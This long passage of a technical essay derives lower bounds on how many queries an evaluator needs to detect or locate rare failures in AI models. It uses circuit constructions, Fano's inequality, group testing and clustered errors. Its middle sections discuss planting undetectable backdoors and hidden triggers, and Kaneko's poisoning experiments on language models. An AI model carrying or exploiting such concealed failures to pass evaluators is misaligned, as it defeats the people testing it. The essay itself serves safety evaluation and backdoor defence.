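One might object that the unsafe class in such arguments is too broad. If a model can be any function, then for every finite transcript there is another model that gives the same answers on the tested inputs and fails on all the rest. But real models are programs of limited size, and a small program may be less able to confine its failures to untested inputs.

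Wu and colleagues show that it can. They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. Here the input has $b$ bits, there are $2^b$ possible inputs, and "yes" means that the model fails. The evaluator has to estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$. Their theorem states that no test with $n$ queries can do this with probability 2/3 for every circuit of modest size if

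$$n\,(2M+1) \le \tfrac14 \cdot 2^b.$$

There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible 20-bit inputs. For $M = 500$, the condition holds for up to 261 queries. The proof shows a slightly stronger result, that 261 queries aren't enough to reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 1,001.

1. Draw the model at random. With probability 1/2 it never fails. Otherwise, pick a random starting point and let the model fail on the 1,001 consecutive inputs that begin there.
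2. Yao's principle lets us consider only deterministic tests. On the safe model, such a test goes through a fixed list of at most 261 inputs.
3. There are 1,047,576 possible starting points, and at most 1,001 of them produce a block that covers a given input. The chance that the block covers at least one of the 261 inputs is therefore at most $261 \times 1{,}001/1{,}047{,}576$, or 24.9%.
4. With probability of at least 75%, then, the unsafe model also passes every query, and the test reaches the same verdict as it does for the safe model. If that verdict is "safe", the test misses the unsafe model at least 75% of the time. If it is "unsafe", the test always raises a false alarm on the safe model. Either way its average error is at least 37.5%.
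5. By Yao's principle, every test errs with probability of at least 37.5% on some model in the two classes.

(In step 3, Wu and colleagues divide by the number of inputs and not by the slightly smaller number of starting points. The correction is about 0.1% and leaves the figure of 261 unchanged.)

The last part of the proof shows that a small circuit can compute the unsafe model. The circuit only has to check that the input, read as a number, is at least the start of the block and at most its end. Each comparison takes a number of gates proportional to $b$. Although the block's start can be written in twenty bits, 261 answers are not enough to detect the block, because nearly all the answers are "pass" under both models and each one therefore reveals very little. The evaluator can therefore still miss the unsafe model even when the size of the program is limited.

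### What ignorance of the location costs

The unsafe model in this example fails on 0.0955% of inputs. An evaluator who draws inputs at random and looks for any failure needs 1,151 queries to bring the chance of a miss below one in three. The theorem shows that 261 queries are too few for that level of reliability, so random sampling needs about 4.4 times as many queries as the lower bound. Reducing the miss probability to 5% takes 3,137 random queries, which matches the $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ rule.

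An evaluator who knew where the failure region was would need only one query, but without that knowledge, choosing queries deliberately has no advantage. Knowing the location doesn't change how many queries random testing needs, because the chance of a hit depends on the region's size, not its location.

The evaluator can do somewhat better than random sampling because the failing inputs are consecutive. Any block of 1,001 consecutive inputs must contain one of 1,047 evenly spaced inputs, so querying those 1,047 always finds the block. If the 1,001 failures could be scattered in any pattern, these queries could miss all of them.

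Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, reach a similar conclusion about fairness audits. In their setting, a platform may replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the audited queries. They prove that if the platform's models can fit any labelling of the inputs, no audit strategy beats random sampling, even one that uses earlier answers to choose each query. This is because the answer to one query then gives no information about the answer to another.

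### One biased prompt among many

Models often fail on a prompt only some of the time. Suppose there are $K = 100$ prompts and a safe model fails on each half the time. An unsafe model does the same on 99 prompts and fails on the remaining one 60% of the time, so $\Delta = 0.1$. The evaluator doesn't know which prompt differs.

Only queries to the biased prompt carry any evidence, because the two models behave identically on the others. The bound for tests that may stop early applies to those queries alone. A verdict with both errors at 5% takes 2.65 units of evidence, and each query to the right prompt provides 0.0204, or roughly $2\Delta^2$. The test must therefore put an average of at least 130 queries to that prompt when the model is safe. But the test has to work wherever the bias is, so the same minimum applies to each of the 100 prompts, which makes about 13,000 queries in total. In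 general,

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1.3\,K}{\Delta^2} \qquad (\eta = 0.05).$$

Wald's test comes close to this. The evaluator runs it on each of the 100 prompts in turn and limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.05% per prompt, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the prompts to at most 5%. A safe prompt then takes about 150 queries on average, and a safe model about 15,000.

Keeping separate records for each prompt matters a great deal. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the bias raises the overall failure rate only from 50% to 50.1%. An evaluator who looks only at the overall score needs about 2.7 million queries to detect that increase.

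Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order $K/\Delta^2$ for estimating the failure rates on all $K$ prompts, and remark that finding just the highest rate is no easier. The remark is correct, but their construction doesn't prove it. They bias each prompt up or down independently at random. With 100 prompts, at least one is almost certainly biased upwards, so an evaluator could state the highest rate without running any queries. Comparing a model with no bias to one with a single biased prompt, as above, does prove it.

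As with two models, $\Delta$ is squared because of the 50% baseline. If a safe model never fails on any prompt, and an unsafe one fails 10% of the time on one of them, the minimum drops from 13,000 queries to about 2,500 and is of order $K/\Delta$.

### Parity functions and the shape of the class

With the parity functions mentioned earlier, a model fails if some unknown selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. By contrast, this kind of fault always covers half of all inputs. If we pair up the inputs that differ only in one selected bit, the model fails on exactly one input in each pair. Seven random queries therefore miss the fault with probability $1/128$, which is below 1%.

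With 20-bit inputs there are 1,048,575 such faulty models, one for each nonempty selection of bits. The circuit theorem has almost the same number of possible blocks. Measured by the number of candidates, the evaluator is about equally ignorant in both cases, but the two cases require very different numbers of queries. The table compares them, assuming $2^{20}$ inputs, a safe model that never fails, and both error rates at 5%.

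| What the evaluator knows about the unsafe model | Possible unsafe models | Every test needs at least | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1,001 known inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails on 1,001 consecutive inputs | 1,047,576 | 942 | 1,047 |
| Fails on any 1,001 inputs | astronomically many | about 2,400 | 3,137 |
| Fails on an odd number of ones in some selection of bits | 1,048,575 | 4 | 5 |

The number of queries needed depends on what share of the possible faults a single well-chosen query can expose. A query exposes half of the parity faults but only about one block in a thousand. Counting the possible failures therefore helps little, and an evaluator who wants a realistic number of queries has to consider which kinds of failure are plausible.

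### Scattering the failures with a hash function

An evaluator can exploit the structure in a block of consecutive failures. Srivastava removes that structure with a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The unsafe model fails on every input whose number is below $p$.

The construction picks a hash function at random from a family whose values at any $n$ different inputs behave exactly like independent random draws. For example, the function can be a polynomial with $n$ random coefficients. Each new input the evaluator tries then fails with probability $p$, regardless of the earlier answers or how the evaluator chose it. The chance of finding a failure within $n$ queries is therefore at most $np$.

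Such a model has to be more complicated than the one with the block, because it stores one coefficient for every query it has to withstand. This is little obstacle, since the coefficients take up less than six kilobytes for 20-bit inputs and 2,302 queries.

Srivastava concludes that if each failure counts as a loss of one, any evaluator who estimates the failure rate in deployment has an expected error of at least $\tfrac{p}{4}(1-np)$ for some model in the class. The proof needs two repairs.

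It claims that after a clean transcript the evaluator's belief is still split evenly between the safe and the unsafe model. That isn't right. The safe model always produces a clean transcript, while the unsafe one does so with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from one half to

$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{1+(1-p)^n}.$$

For $p = 0.001$, the probability that the model is unsafe is 47% after 125 clean queries and 9% after 2,302. If the proof's wording were correct, passing any number of tests would not be evidence of safety.

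The bound still holds. After a clean transcript, the evaluator must report a single number. The true failure rate is zero for the safe model and about $p$ for the unsafe one, so the two possible errors add up to at least about $p$. The unsafe model produces a clean transcript with probability $(1-p)^n$, and each model has a prior probability of one half, so the average error is at least about $\tfrac{p}{2}(1-p)^n$, which is at least twice the bound Srivastava claims.

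The words "about $p$" depend on the second repair. The theorem puts no restriction on the inputs that occur in deployment. If deployment consisted of just 100 inputs and the evaluator knew them, 100 queries would reveal the failure rate exactly and there would be no error at all. The argument needs deployment to be spread over many more inputs than the evaluator can query. (It also needs the hash values to be independent for $n+1$ inputs instead of $n$, so that the answers say nothing about an input outside the transcript. One more coefficient takes care of that.)

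With these repairs, the construction shows that no way of choosing inputs detects scattered failures better than random sampling. The lowest possible average error for a verdict is $(1-p)^n/2$, as in the two-model problem with random inputs, so reducing it to 5% at a failure rate of one in a thousand also takes 2,302 queries. Adaptive testing can still help when failures come with warning signs or in clusters, which they don't in this class.

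### Hiding failures from anyone with limited computing power

All the bounds so far hold even if the evaluator has unlimited computing power, and most of them assume that the evaluator can't look inside the model. Cryptography can hide a failure region even from an evaluator who can look inside, provided that the evaluator's computing power is limited.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results of this kind about backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that make a model misbehave on inputs that only someone with a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ. For some simple training methods, the developer can add one that even a tester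 with the model's full weights and training data can't detect.

Srivastava proves a related theorem for testers who only see answers. If certain functions are infeasible to invert without a secret, there is a class of models for which efficient testers do at most negligibly better than guessing, while someone who holds the secret can trigger the unsafe behaviour every time. Srivastava notes that the result no longer holds if the tester can compute the function in question, so it doesn't automatically apply to every hidden trigger.

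It may be easier to recognise a bad input once it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a peer-reviewed paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), studies a game in which a defender has the full description of a function and a single input, and must decide whether an attacker altered the function at that input. The attacker must change the function at a randomly chosen input, but may change it on only a small share of inputs overall.

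A defender with unlimited computing power can learn a normal version of the function from random samples and check whether it agrees with the actual function on the suspicious input. Rare alterations are the easiest to catch this way because they seldom contaminate the samples, though they are the hardest for an evaluator who has to find the bad input. The altered share of inputs must be small compared with one divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

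The structure of the class matters again when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. But a very simple defence works for small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches an answer, and it reaches an answer that applies to very few inputs only after many checks. Random inputs rarely need that many checks in a small tree, so the defender only has to flag those that do.

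### Whether trained models hide failures this well

One objection is that developers don't train models by drawing random polynomials. Srivastava concedes that the bounds concern worst-case classes and don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers.

A recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), gives this reply some support. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples gives the model a rule that works on new inputs, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. Such attackers therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

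Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers, and the models had to learn a secret rule that applied to half of all lists. When the rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights, both the models and the defenders scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The attacked models had still memorised much of their training data, scoring 82% to 87% on those examples.

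This makes it less likely that cryptographic hiding arises from bad training data. It doesn't cover developers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues plant their backdoors. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the failure, which an evaluator with a clean transcript doesn't have.

For the block of 1,001 inputs, finding a first failure takes around a thousand queries, but finding the exact start of the block then takes only ten more, because the evaluator can repeatedly halve the range of possible starting points. A rule that is very easy to learn from examples can still apply so rarely that random testing never produces an example.

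Access to the weights can help with the first task. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor fired only if the input contained all of several secret strings. An existing search method used the model's weights to propose likely triggers, and the defender then learned the rule from the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

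So the reply is strongest against the cryptographic constructions and weakest against the simple block. Checking whether a number lies between two limits is about as simple a rule as a network could contain, and a fault of that kind could arise without a malicious developer. I expect most accidental failures to be easier to find than a block in a random place, since they probably cluster around unusual topics or formats that testers can guess. But an evaluator who relies on this risks missing a failure that lies elsewhere.

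Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that the block lies within a particular 1% of the inputs. If it does, 30 random queries from that 1% find it with 95% probability, about a hundredth of the 3,137 queries needed without the guess. If the guess is wrong, they never find it. The overall chance of missing the unsafe model is then 14.5%, and further queries within the same 1% cannot bring it below 10%.

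## Identifying one model among many with Fano's inequality

After learning that a model is unsafe, an evaluator often needs to find out what is wrong with it. For example, a developer who knows that a model has a hidden trigger phrase can't filter out the phrase without knowing what it is. In this identification problem, the evaluator must pick the right model from a list of $K$ candidates. Fano's inequality, which dates to Robert Fano's 1952 class notes at MIT, limits how often any evaluator can pick correctly.

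### The inequality and its proof

Number the candidates from 1 to $K$. Let $V$ be the true candidate's number, drawn with equal probabilities, and let $\hat V$ be the evaluator's guess. As before, a lower bound for the random draw also holds for the worst case.

The proof needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy $H(V)$ is the average of $\ln(1/\text{probability})$ over the possible values of $V$. It equals $\ln K$ when all $K$ values are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the answer to a fair yes-or-no question carries $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, or one bit. For an event with probability $e$ the entropy is

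$$H_2(e) = e\ln\frac1e + (1-e)\ln\frac1{1-e},$$

which is largest, at $\ln 2$, when $e$ is one half. Finally, $H(V|\hat V)$ is the average uncertainty about the true candidate that remains for someone who hears only the guess.

If the guess is wrong with probability $e$, Fano's inequality states that

$$H(V|\hat V) \;\le\; H_2(e) + e\ln(K-1).$$

The survey chapter *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives the standard proof, which splits the remaining uncertainty into two questions.

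1. Let $E$ record whether the guess is wrong. Anyone who knows both $V$ and $\hat V$ also knows $E$, so adding $E$ to the list of unknowns changes nothing, and $H(V|\hat V) = H(V,E|\hat V)$.
2. One can resolve the two unknowns one after the other. Their joint uncertainty is the uncertainty about $E$ plus whatever uncertainty about $V$ is left once $E$ is known.
3. The first part is at most $H_2(e)$, because hearing the guess can't increase the average uncertainty about $E$.
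4. If the guess is right, nothing is left to resolve. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $e$, the true candidate is one of the other $K-1$, and the uncertainty is at most $\ln(K-1)$. The second part is therefore at most $e\ln(K-1)$.

The mutual information $I(V;\hat V)$ is the starting uncertainty $\ln K$ minus the remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(V;\hat V) \;\ge\; \ln K - H_2(e) - e\ln(K-1).$$

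This is the full form. Replacing $H_2(e)$ with its maximum $\ln 2$, and $K-1$ with $K$, gives the simplified form that most papers use:

$$e \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(V;\hat V) + \ln 2}{\ln K}.$$

For 1,024 candidates and an error probability of 10%, the full form requires at least 5.91 nats of information and the simplified form at least 5.55. With this many candidates, the simplification weakens the bound only slightly.

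### From information to a number of queries

By the data processing inequality, the guess can't contain more information about the candidate than the transcript does. If the answers are independent given the candidate and the queries, the information in the transcript is at most the sum of the information in each answer. To see this, note that the entropy of the transcript is at most the sum of the answers' entropies. Given the candidate, the two are equal, and subtracting this equality from the inequality gives the bound. Later sections cover answers that depend on one another and queries chosen based on earlier answers, which need extra care.

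So if no answer can provide more than $C$ nats, identification with error probability $\eta$ needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln K - H_2(\eta) - \eta\ln(K-1)}{C} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta)\ln K - \ln 2}{C}$$

queries. The numerator is easy to calculate, and most of the work goes into finding a good cap $C$.

The information in one answer is the average KL divergence from each candidate's answer distribution $P_v$ to the blend $\bar P$ of all of them. The blend can be awkward to work with, but any other distribution $Q$ can take its place, since

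$$\frac1K\sum_v \mathrm{KL}(P_v\|Q) \;=\; I(V;Y) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar P\|Q) \;\ge\; I(V;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the answer. It is therefore enough to find one reference coin that resembles every candidate. Scarlett and Cevher also list a simple upper bound on the KL divergence itself, the $\chi^2$ divergence. For pass-or-fail answers this is the squared difference between the two pass rates, divided by $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reference coin's pass rate.

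Now suppose that there are 1,024 candidates, and that on any given prompt each of them passes with probability either 45% or 55%, so that $\Delta = 0.1$. A reference coin halfway between the two rates is $\Delta/2$ away from both. As long as that midpoint lies between 25% and 75%, $r(1-r)$ is at least $3/16$, and one answer provides at most

$$\frac{(\Delta/2)^2}{3/16} = \frac{4\Delta^2}{3} \approx 0.0133 \text{ nats}.$$

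Under the simplified form, 90% correct identification requires $0.9\ln 1{,}024 - \ln 2 = 5.545$ nats. Dividing by 0.0133 gives a minimum of 416 queries.

That number is valid but could be much higher, because the factor $3/16$ allows for midpoints as far out as 25%. The midpoint here is exactly 50%, which lowers the cap to $\Delta^2$. Calculating the KL divergence directly, without the $\chi^2$ divergence, gives $\ln 2 - H_2(0.45) = 0.00501$ nats. The table shows what each cap implies.

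| Cap on one answer | Nats | Queries, simplified form | Queries, full form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.693 | 8 | 9 |
| $4\Delta^2/3$ | 0.0133 | 416 | 444 |
| $\Delta^2$ | 0.0100 | 555 | 592 |
| Exact | 0.00501 | 1,108 | 1,181 |

All of these are correct lower bounds on the same problem, and the best is within a factor of two of what an evaluator can achieve. If the candidates' patterns of weak and strong prompts are as different as possible, about 2,100 queries are enough (by a normal approximation). The evaluator scores each candidate by how often the answers match its pattern and picks the one with the highest score.

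### How to choose the candidates

The example started with a given list of candidates. In most proofs the evaluator faces a huge class of models, and proving a lower bound requires choosing $K$ of them that are hard to tell apart. Scarlett and Cevher call this choice "somewhat of an art" because three aims conflict. The list should be long, and the models on it should give nearly the same answers but still differ enough that confusing two of them is a real mistake.

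Wu and colleagues give an example of this for estimating a model's failure rate on many overlapping groups of prompts. In a version with round numbers, there are 2,048 prompts and 1,024 groups. Each group contains half of the prompts, and any two groups share exactly 512. Candidate $j$ fails 55% of the time on the prompts in group $j$ and 45% of the time on all others.

Candidate $j$ has a failure rate of 55% on group $j$ and 50% on every other group, because half of any other group lies inside group $j$ and half outside. An evaluator who estimates all 1,024 group failure rates to within less than 2.5 percentage points can therefore tell which candidate is running. So estimating the rates that accurately, with 90% confidence, takes at least 1,181 queries, the number needed to identify the candidate.

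The candidates differ by at most ten percentage points on any single answer. Wu and colleagues let the overlaps vary slightly around a quarter, so they need far fewer prompts, on the order of $\ln K$. Their bound is of order $\ln K/\Delta^2$ and shows that the number of groups matters even when the groups overlap heavily.

In that formula, the minimum number of queries depends much more on the gap than on the number of candidates. Going from 1,024 candidates to about a million only raises the minimum from 1,181 queries to 2,427, while halving the gap instead raises it to about 4,700. To get a strong bound, it is therefore worth giving up many candidates, if necessary, to bring the remaining ones closer together.

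The number of queries needed also depends on how each query divides the candidates. When every prompt splits the list in half, each answer provides close to the maximum of 0.00501 nats. Suppose instead that each candidate has a single weak prompt of its own, which it passes 45% of the time, and that it passes every other prompt 55% of the time. Each query then tests for only one of the 1,024 candidates, so its answer provides only about 0.00002 nats, and an evaluator who fixes the queries in advance needs at least 300,000 of them.

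### How a loose cap misleads

The caps in the table differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The first, one bit per answer, can be far too optimistic, though it has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the models.

Suppose an evaluator divides possible requests into 32 topics and 32 languages, which makes 1,024 cells. The model fails on every request in one cell and on no others, and the evaluator has to find that cell. Ten yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities, while nine allow at most 512 different transcripts and so at most 512 different guesses. Counting one bit per answer therefore suggests about 10 queries.

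The true number is 921. If the evaluator tries $n$ different cells, there is a chance of $n/1{,}024$ that one of them is the failing cell. If none is, the evaluator has to guess among the remaining $1{,}024 - n$ cells, and the guess adds one more chance in 1,024. So

$$\text{probability of success} = \frac{n+1}{1{,}024},$$

which first reaches 90% at $n = 921$. As with the 1,000 prompts in the previous section, an adaptive test does no better.

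A better cap, the entropy of a single cell's answer, gives a much closer bound. A cell fails with probability $1/1{,}024$, so this entropy is $H_2(1/1{,}024) = 0.00775$ nats, or about a ninetieth of a bit. With this cap, the simplified form requires 716 queries and the full form requires 764.

Part of the remaining difference comes from adding up the information in each answer as if the answers were unrelated. Each "pass" makes the remaining cells more suspect, so later answers carry a different amount of information from the first. With the exact information in the whole transcript, the full form gives 827 queries.

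The last step, from 827 to 921, is due to a weakness of Fano's inequality itself. After 827 clean answers, the evaluator has ruled out 827 cells. The calculation counts all of this as information about $V$, but very little of it helps the evaluator name the right cell.

Scarlett and Cevher point out that the count from Fano's inequality typically shrinks in proportion to $1-\eta$ as the evaluator tolerates more errors, even though the real requirement may hardly change. With one bit per answer and 1,024 candidates, the simplified form gives 8 queries for 90% success and only 4 for 50%. Counting transcripts shows that the true minimums are 10 and 9. The inequality is better for showing how the count grows with $K$ and $\Delta$ than for deciding how many queries to run.

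### Locating a hazard by testing many at once

Ten queries would be enough to find the failing cell if each query could test half of the cells at once. A query to a single cell can't do this, but some hazards allow broader queries. Suppose that one of 1,024 phrases is a trigger, and that the model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains it, whatever else the prompt contains. The evaluator gives each phrase a ten-digit binary number and puts into the $i$-th prompt every phrase whose $i$-th digit is one. The ten answers then give the digits of the trigger's number.

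Statisticians call this group testing. It was first used in medicine, where laboratories pool blood samples and test the mixture. Scarlett and Cevher apply Fano's inequality to the version in which test results can be wrong. If the judge misreads one answer in ten at random, each answer provides at most $\ln 2 - H_2(0.1) = 0.368$ nats, a little over half a bit, and finding the trigger with 90% probability takes at least 17 queries. The example with pass rates of 45% and 55% is the same problem with a judge who misreads 45% of the answers, which is why it needs so many more queries.

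If three of the 1,024 phrases are triggers, there are about 178 million possible sets of three, but the minimum rises to only 46 queries. Scarlett and Cevher report that the bound has the right order of magnitude whenever hazards are rare among the items tested.

I doubt that pooling works for every real trigger. A prompt with 512 phrases looks nothing like an ordinary request, and a model might ignore a trigger in the middle of such a list. If pooling weakens the response, the misreading rate rises, and so does the number of queries needed. But pooling could reduce that number from more than 900 to 17, so an evaluator who has to locate a hazard should at least check whether it works.

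An evaluator may also be content with a shortlist. For this, Scarlett and Cevher give a second version of the inequality, called approximate recovery. If every possible report is acceptable for at most $M$ of the $K$ candidates, then

$$e \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln(K/M)}.$$

The proof is the same as before, except that a correct report now leaves up to $M$ possibilities open. When every report is acceptable for exactly $M$ candidates, the full form is

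$$I \;\ge\; \ln\frac KM - H_2(e) - e\ln\frac{K-M}{M}.$$

With a single trigger and the same unreliable judge, identifying the trigger phrase takes at least 17 queries. Narrowing the list to 32 phrases that include the right one, a thirty-second of its original length, takes at least 8, about half as many. When there are many hazards, allowing the evaluator to miss a tenth of them helps less, lowering the bound by only about a tenth.

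### Why a verdict needs a different bound

It's natural to try the same inequality on the question of whether a model is safe. With one safe and one unsafe candidate, $K = 2$, and the simplified form becomes

$$e \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln 2} = -\frac{I}{\ln 2}.$$

An error probability is never negative, so this bound rules out nothing, no matter how few queries the evaluator runs. The bound is this weak because it replaces $H_2(e)$ with $\ln 2$. That overstates the term by at most $\ln 2$, which is a tenth of the starting uncertainty when there are 1,024 candidates and all of it when there are two.

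The full form survives, because $\ln(K-1)$ is zero and what remains is

$$I \;\ge\; \ln 2 - H_2(\eta).$$

*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026), a preprint, makes the same substitution to bound how often the most likely of $K$ answers is wrong. It notes that the simplified bound is vacuous when the entropy of the answers is below $\ln 2$. For two possible answers, it uses the full form of Fano's inequality.

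For a verdict with an error probability of 5%, the full form of Fano's inequality requires 0.495 nats of information. If the safe model fails 0.1% of the time and the unsafe one 0.2%, each query provides 0.000085 nats, so the evaluator needs at least about 5,800 queries. The Hellinger bound for the same pair was 9,367, and the best fixed-length test needs about 15,700. The Fano bound never rises above about 8,150, however small $\eta$ is, because the numerator can't exceed $\ln 2$. It is correct but has no advantage over the bounds for two hypotheses.

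Adding candidates does not strengthen the bound if half are safe, half are unsafe, and the evaluator only has to give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". With 1,024 candidates, each verdict is acceptable for 512 of them, so $K/M = 2$. The simplified version of approximate recovery then has $\ln 2$ in the denominator again and is still vacuous. The full version reduces to $\ln 2 - H_2(\eta)$, exactly what two candidates give.

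The bound can be far too low because it depends only on how many candidates each verdict fits, not on which ones. Suppose each candidate has a ten-digit binary label, each of ten possible queries reveals one digit without error, and the safe candidates are those with an even number of ones. After nine queries the evaluator still has no idea whether the model is safe, because the last digit decides it, so all ten queries are necessary. But the full form requires at most one bit of information, and each answer provides one bit, so it gives a minimum of one query.

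The mixture method from the previous section gives the correct answer here. A randomly drawn safe candidate and a randomly drawn unsafe one produce the same distribution of answers to any nine queries, so the total variation distance between the two mixtures is zero and no test does better than chance. Mixtures suit a safe-or-unsafe verdict because they average over the differences within each class, which the evaluator doesn't need to resolve, and keep only the difference between the classes. Srivastava's bounds on detecting hidden triggers follow this pattern and have no term for the number of possible triggers.

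Statisticians have a third standard method, named after Patrice Assouad, for models that differ in a list of yes-or-no properties. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024, preprint) derives all three methods from one inequality that also covers evaluators who choose each query based on earlier answers. Fano's method normally requires candidates so far apart that no answer is good for two of them. The paper replaces this requirement with a condition on how well the same procedure would do on "ghost data", which come from a fixed reference distribution instead of the true model. The classical methods are special cases, so the choice between them mostly depends on which one makes the calculation easy.

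The number of extra queries needed to identify a model, beyond those needed to judge whether it is safe, depends on the kind of fault. For parity functions on 20-bit inputs, five queries are enough to judge safety with both error rates at 5%. Finding out which bits the model uses takes 20 queries, because there are about a million possible selections and 19 one-bit answers can distinguish at most half of them. Twenty queries are enough if each input has a 1 in a different position and 0s elsewhere, since each answer then shows whether the model uses that bit.

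Detecting that a model has a failing cell takes almost as many queries as identifying the cell. To tell a model that fails in one unknown cell out of 1,024 from a model that never fails, with both error rates at 10%, the evaluator needs at least 911 queries, compared with 921 to identify the cell. The difference is small because the only evidence that the model is unsafe is the failure itself, and an evaluator who sees it also knows which cell it is in.

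## How dependence between queries changes the count

Nearly all the counts so far come from adding up the evidence in individual answers, which assumes that the answers are independent once the model is fixed. Real tests often violate this assumption because evaluators write twenty variants of one prompt, a single judge scores every answer, or an agent remembers earlier parts of the conversation. Such dependence can make 1,000 queries only as informative as 50 independent ones, though some kinds of dependence reduce the number of queries a test needs.

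### The chain rule for information

Let $V$ again be the number of the true candidate, and let $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be the answers. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in the transcript into one term per answer:

$$I(V;Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n I(V;Y_i\,|\,Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

The $i$th term is the information that answer $i$ adds for someone who already knows the earlier answers. The rule holds no matter how the answers depend on one another.

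If the answers are independent given the model, knowing the earlier answers can't make a later one more informative, so each term is at most $I(V;Y_i)$. The total is then at most the sum of these single-query values, which is the bound used to derive the query counts from Fano's inequality.

Without independence, this cap can fail completely. Suppose an evaluator asks the same yes-or-no question twice in one conversation. A safe model picks an answer at random and repeats it, while an unsafe model picks an answer at random and then gives the opposite. Either answer alone gives no information about whether the model is safe, but the two together settle it. Formally, let $\theta$ be a fair coin that decides whether the model is safe (0) or unsafe (1), and let $Z$ be a second, independent fair coin that the model tosses at the start of each conversation. The first answer is $\theta$ XOR $Z$,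 which is 1 if exactly one of the two coins shows 1, and the second answer is $Z$.

Each model answers "yes" to each question half the time, so one answer alone carries no information about $\theta$. The two answers together reveal $\theta$, which gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats of information. The information from single queries sums to zero, so an evaluator who used that sum as a cap on the total would conclude that no number of queries is enough, when two queries are enough.

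The cap of one bit per answer still holds, because $n$ yes-or-no answers together have at most $n\ln 2$ nats of entropy. Any tighter cap on a single answer requires an argument that the answers don't share something like $Z$.

### What twenty variants of a prompt are worth

More often, dependence makes later answers repeat earlier ones. Suppose an evaluator writes $n/c$ templates and puts $c$ variants of each to the model. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$, two scores from the same template have correlation $\rho$, and scores from different templates are independent. The variance of the total score is the sum of the $n$ variances plus the covariances between scores. Each score has $c-1$ partners from its own template, so

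$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total}) = n\sigma^2 + n(c-1)\rho\,\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,\bigl[1+(c-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent scores would give $n\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. Dividing by it gives the number of independent queries that would measure the failure rate equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}.$$

With 50 templates, 20 variants of each and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 queries give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. Writing more variants hardly helps, because as the number per template, $c$, grows, the effective number of queries approaches the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 167 here. To get the precision of 1,000 independent queries with 20 variants per template, an evaluator has to write 335 templates and run 6,700 queries.

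### Why rare failures suffer more

Now suppose that failure belongs to the template. The model fails on every variant of 1% of templates and passes every variant of the rest. A thousand independent queries would show a failure with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. With 50 templates of 20 variants each, the probability is only

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%.$$

A single query to each of 299 different templates would raise it to 95%.

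In this case $\rho = 1$, and the formula correctly gives an effective number of 50. For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the formula is less reliable, because it describes the precision of an average and not the chance of seeing a rare event. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of queries with $\rho = 0.3$. The first has a weakness in about 3.3% of templates and fails on 31% of their variants. The second fails on every variant of 0.3% of templates and on a scattered 0.7% of all other queries. The same 1,000 queries reveal a failure with probability 81% for the first model and 99.9% for the second, whereas a calculation from the effective number of 149 would give 78% for both. An evaluator who wants to catch rare failures therefore needs some idea of how they cluster, which $\rho$ alone doesn't provide.

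### Measurements of clustering

Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this problem, came into language-model testing through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a preprint from the AI company Anthropic. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average score. The clustered version starts from the ordinary one and adds the products of deviations for every pair of scores in the same group:

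$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\;\sum_{i\ne j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s),$$

where $s_i$ is the score on query $i$ and $\bar s$ the average. If the scores in a group tend to rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

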